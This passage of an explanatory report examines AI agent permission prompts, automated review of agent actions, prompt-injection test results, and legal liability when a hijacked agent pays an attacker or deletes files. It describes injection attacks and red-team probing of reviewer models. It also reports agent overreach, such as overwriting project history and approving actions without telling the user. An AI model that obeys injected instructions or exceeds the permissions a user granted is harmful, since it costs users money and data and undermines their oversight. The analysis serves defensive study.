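But users can only be said to choose if the controls do what their labels suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found several that did not:

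- In the Claude chatbot, a setting called "Needs approval" sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. In one case Claude created an email draft this way.
- In Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder from a session that already had it. New sessions started without the access, but reopening an old one restored it.
- In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no permission settings for the remote browser. The agent opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before doing the same.

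Michael and Roesner conclude that frequent prompts can create the "appearance" of control while users have less control than they think. They could only observe the products they studied from outside, and the vendors have since changed some of those products.

Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that technically skilled people know how to isolate an agent or avoid risky connectors, but that Cowork's intended users usually don't.

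Vendors can therefore fairly be accused of shifting blame when they ask users to detect an attack, because most people cannot recognise a hijacked agent from its activity display, and no wording on a help page will change that. The accusation is much weaker when vendors ask users to limit access, since most people can choose a folder, if the software then respects the choice.

### From prompts to automated review

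Anthropic's solution was to ask users for confirmation less often. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used automated review by default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. When the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to confirmation prompts.

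In April 2026, Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that none relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. They took this as evidence that human participation is indispensable. Common practice is a weak argument for that conclusion, since companies may keep prompts because they are familiar or because they shift responsibility, but Wang and colleagues also gave better arguments for it.

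An attacker who can hijack an agent may also be able to hijack the model that reviews it. Anthropic's design partly deals with this by showing the reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Injected text therefore does not reach the reviewing model directly.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a reviewing model has no access to what the user left unsaid, and Anthropic's results support this. The version of automated review that Anthropic described in March let through about nine (17%) of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request for Claude to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some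 of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes stop overreach. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic compared sessions with manual approval to sessions with automated review, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade each session for harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The model identified serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

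This points the same way as the experiment with 1,053 testers, but it is much weaker evidence. Automated review was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it and may have been doing different work. The sessions came only from accounts that had let Anthropic use their data. Most importantly, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If each mode led to six serious harms, but the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic did not publish the counts that would rule this out.

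All 720 attempts failed in Trajectory Labs' injection test, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, it could be closer to 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

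Nearly all of these attacks failed against Claude even without review, so the clearest evidence that review helps comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated review. By that measure, review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current figure may be different.

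Anthropic also gave Apollo Research, an AI safety company, two weeks to look for dangerous actions that the reviewer would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, its miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Willison accepted that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he wanted "more independent confirmation" of the injection results. He had in mind a software package whose instructions include a malicious installation step. An agent following that step would be doing roughly what the user had asked, and Willison could not see how a reviewer would catch it. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

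The other large vendors still rely more on prompts, as in OpenAI's cloud browser and Microsoft's preview features in Windows. When Michael and Roesner tested Codex, its automated review was off by default. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of coding agents. They found that Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's VS Code Copilot asked the user before their built-in tools changed a project's files, and blocked those tools from accessing files outside the project. Codex changed project files without asking but ran shell commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files those commands can access. If a command fails there, Codex asks the user whether to run it again without the sandbox.

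## Who should bear the loss when a hijacked agent acts

Because so many agents still rely on confirmation prompts, a user who loses money or files to a hijacked agent will often have clicked "approve" first. Suppose a woman asks an agent to pay a roofer's invoice and remove duplicate photos from a folder. An attacker has sent her an email that looks like the roofer's and contains hidden instructions. The agent shows the prompt "Pay invoice ($900) and remove duplicates?" and she approves. The agent sends the $900 to a stranger and permanently deletes her family photos, which she had not backed up.

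The attacker ought to pay, but the user will probably never learn who that was. That leaves the user, her bank or the vendor to bear the loss. The vendor could argue that the user should bear it because she accepted a warning about prompt injection, approved the action, and agreed to the terms of service.

### What the user agreed to

Someone's choice to accept a warning can be a fair reason to leave the loss with them, and Ausness (2014) notes in *Danger Is My Business* that public policy also favours letting people buy cheaper, less safe products. But this user wanted the agent to pay a bill, and she could heed the warning completely only by not using the agent for that. She may also have missed the warning, as most people did in Li and colleagues' experiment. The argument from choice would be stronger if she had turned down a safer setting that could have done the same job.

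Her approval covers what the prompt showed her, which was a payment to the roofer and the removal of duplicates. If somebody signs a cheque and a thief then changes the payee's name, the signature does not show they agreed to pay the thief. The vendor would have a better case if the prompt had named an unfamiliar recipient and listed the photos. Even then, most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a vendor that knows about such results can't treat a click as proof of a considered decision.

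Terms of service add little to this, since few people read them and hardly anyone can negotiate them. Cowork's terms make users responsible for Claude's actions, but the effect of such wording depends on the applicable law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's point that contracts between vendors and the businesses that deploy their agents do not bind consumers. But a US court might enforce a clause in a consumer's own agreement with the vendor that limits what the vendor owes for lost photos.

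### Design defects and warnings in US law

Product liability law lets people recover losses from the seller of a defective product. In the US it is mostly state law, and many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failure to warn if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. A product has a design defect if the same is true of a reasonable alternative design.

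Vendors openly warn about prompt injection, so the user would do better to challenge the design rather than the warning. Comment l (lower-case L) to section 2 of the Restatement requires a safer design, where one is reasonably possible, over a warning that leaves a significant risk. Warnings are "not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) illustrates this rule. Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker flying through the air, but Martinez ignored every precaution listed. He thought the rim was the right size because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. The jury put all the blame on the manufacturer, Goodrich, because a stronger wire bead (the part that grips the rim) would have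 prevented the explosion.

The court upheld the compensation award and treated the warning as one factor for a jury to weigh. It also relied on evidence that three competitors had introduced the safer type of bead between 1977 and 1982. Goodrich followed in 1991, a year after making this tyre. The dissenting justices thought the clear warning should have settled the case.

An AI vendor could answer with another part of comment l. Where no safer design is reasonably possible, an adequate warning is normally enough, and nobody knows how to build an agent that attackers can't hijack. This is probably the vendor's best argument, but the alternative design only has to reduce the risk. The vendor could have named the recipient in the confirmation prompt, delayed first payments to strangers, kept deleted files for a month, or added automated review.

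The user would still have to show that the benefits of the alternative outweigh its drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness. Suppose that one in 10,000 first payments to a new recipient goes to an attacker, that the average loss is $900, and that a one-day delay would prevent 80% of those losses. The delay would then save about 7 cents per payment, and many users would pay more than that to avoid waiting. Keeping deleted files for a month costs very little and doesn't inconvenience anyone. On design alone, then, she has a stronger claim for the deleted photos than for the money.

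Anthropic's comparison of automated review with human approval could help a plaintiff show that a better safeguard existed. She would also need to show that it was available at the time and would probably have stopped the attack. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use improvements a company made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, so a competitor's safeguard already in use before the injury is safer evidence. Awkwardly, a vendor that publishes tests of its own prompts gives future plaintiffs material to use against it.

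A product liability claim could also fail before a court considers safeguards, because software may not count as a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the Restatement's description of products as "tangible personal property", which does not obviously include software on a vendor's servers. Courts may extend that description, and according to PYMNTS, Florida's attorney general has already brought a product liability claim against OpenAI.

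The type of loss is also a problem because, as Ausness notes, the Restatement makes sellers liable for "harm to persons or property". The $900 loss is purely financial, and courts usually leave such losses to contract law and other rules. The photos qualify only if the court accepts that digital files are property. Martinez was physically injured, so he faced neither problem.

### Whether the bank must refund the $900

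The user's quickest way to recover the $900 is probably through her bank. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. Separate rules cover credit cards.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Carelessness doesn't increase the consumer's liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. No agreement can waive her rights under the Act, so the vendor's terms could not take them away. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, limit her liability to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or other means of access within two business days of learning about it.

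All of this depends on whether the payment was unauthorised, and the existing rules offer two analogies that support opposite answers. Under official CFPB commentary (2016), a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access to an account is fully liable for the transfers if that person exceeds their authority, unless she has already notified the bank. A bank could argue that the agent is like the co-worker.

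But the CFPB also treats a payment as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays from the mobile wallet. This seems closer to prompt injection, because an outsider with no authority has taken control of something the consumer uses to pay. The co-worker is a better comparison for overreach, where an agent spends too much without an attacker.

Regulation E's definition requires someone other than the consumer to initiate the transfer, so the bank could also argue that she initiated it herself when she clicked to approve it. She could reply that she approved a payment to the roofer and that the attacker initiated a different one. If the bank's argument succeeded, she would lose the refund because she had approved a prompt that failed to stop the attack, and she might have been better off with an agent that never asked for confirmation.

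The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) asked whether a consumer has authorised an agent's transaction, and warned that banks might unwittingly bear the risk of agents' mistakes. A refund from the bank would help the user but move the loss to a company that neither designed the agent nor chose its safeguards. The bank would then have a reason to pursue the vendor or to block agents altogether. A vendor that issued its own payment wallet and agreed to make transfers for users could take on a bank's duties to investigate and correct errors, because the CFPB's definition of a financial institution includes such companies.

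### The photos under European law

The EU rewrote its product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). According to the European Parliament, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product whose software is substantially modified counts as new. An update that let an agent sign in to accounts, when the original could only read public websites, might count as a substantial modification if the vendor had not foreseen the change in its first risk assessment.

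The directive treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the general public has a right to expect, and a cybersecurity vulnerability can be enough to make it defective. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive's recitals, which explain its rules, also require courts to consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse caused by a lack of concentration. Their example is a person operating machinery, but someone who approves a fiftieth prompt without reading it is a close parallel.

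If the agent is defective, the vendor cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker or exclude it in the terms of service. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install a security update. The vendor would presumably argue that she was also negligent in clicking to approve the agent's action. That argument looks weak if the confirmation prompt concealed the attack, and it would be strange to hold an ordinary lapse of attention fully against her when the vendor had to allow for such lapses.

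The vendor could also argue that prompt injection is so well publicised that nobody has a right to expect an agent immune to it. The directive leaves that question to the courts. It excuses manufacturers from liability for defects that scientific knowledge could not have revealed at the time, but vendors can hardly use this defence for a weakness they describe on their own websites. The user must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that a defect is likely.

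The directive would let her recover only part of her loss. It covers the destruction of data, provided that she did not also use the data for work. She could claim material losses, such as the cost of hiring a specialist to recover the photos. But most of the value of family photos is sentimental, and compensation for that depends on national law. The $900 is a pure economic loss, which doesn't by itself give her a claim under the directive, so she would need to rely on payment law, contract law or some other national rule to recover it.

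It doesn't cover privacy infringements either. If the attacker had copied the photos, as PromptArmor did with confidential files in Cowork, instead of deleting them, she would have to turn to data protection law.

### Proposals for dividing the loss

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would allocate responsibility according to how the user and the agent interacted. A court would read the agent's log and ask whether the harmful step served the goal the user set, whether it stayed within the permissions she granted, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without confirmation. If the agent chose a harmful way to pursue her goal, her liability would depend on whether she controlled or knowingly approved that choice. If the agent pursued a goal she never saw, the developer would be strictly liable, even without proof of carelessness.

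None of Yao's four cases involves prompt injection. Yao's approach would probably put the loss on the developer here, because sending money to the attacker had nothing to do with paying the roofer and the confirmation prompt did not reveal it. If the prompt had named the stranger as the recipient, the log would count against the user. Yao would also let a court increase her share if she had knowingly granted blanket payment authority or given an informed, specific waiver of control.

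An advantage of this proposal is that it takes into account what the user could actually see. One difficulty is that the vendor usually controls the log. Yao suggests that courts hold missing or unreliable records against the company that controls them. A bigger difficulty is that the proposal requires a confirmation prompt before every high-risk action. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to these prompts and calls for experiments. Until those are done, a vendor could meet the standard with clear prompts that many people approve without reading.

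Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that companies should be liable for the AI they deploy just as they are for their human employees, because otherwise they could escape liability by replacing people with software. He cites a German court that held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the arguments that "users can check for themselves" and that people know not to trust AI blindly.

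That defence resembles a vendor's appeal to confirmation prompts. But the ruling is only a useful comparison, not a precedent for the $900, because it concerned search summaries, which the court regarded as an expression of Google's own business. An agent acts on a user's instructions and often through her account.

Schneier's principle could leave people to bear the losses caused by agents they use at home. He writes that an agent acts for "the person or organization that deploys" it, and a vendor could say that the user deployed a home agent. But he seems to want the provider to pay, since he asks why anyone would trust Visa and OpenAI's planned shopping agents if Visa won't take responsibility for unwanted purchases. To make the provider pay, the rule would have to depend on who designed the agent and set its safeguards, not only on who switched it on.

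The case for shared fault is that users control what an agent can reach. If vendors paid for every loss, careful users would pay higher prices to cover reckless ones, and users would have little reason to set spending limits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that under UK negligence law, users may owe compensation to people their agents harm. It adds that a user's negligence is hard to establish while an agent's decisions are difficult to foresee, but that such claims may become more relevant as the risks become better known.

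Splitting fault works best when the user understood the choice she is blamed for. If she had removed a $100 spending cap for no good reason and a court put 30% of the fault on her, she would bear $270 of the $900 loss. In the original example, she gave the agent a folder and a means of payment for a task that needed both, which is hard to call reckless, and she missed an attack that the prompt did not show. The vendor could have changed the prompt for every user and can spread the remaining losses across all of them, so the vendor should bear the loss by default. The user's share, if any, should depend on the access she chose to grant or on a danger that the prompt made plain.

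### Where US law stands

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. As Yao notes, this doesn't settle how to divide responsibility. The vendor in the example could not simply blame the agent, but it could still deny that the design was defective or point to the user's click. If the agent had harmed somebody else, the user could not blame its autonomy either.

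The court cases PYMNTS describes do not settle the question either. In one, a federal court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, although the users had. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reported in September that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

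The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that legal experts doubt current law can hold creators liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody might be liable.

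By October, members of Congress had made two proposals that would affect this user very differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It would probably not help her, because her agent was attacked and did not hack anyone. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would matter most when the vendor had used every sensible safeguard and an attacker still got through.
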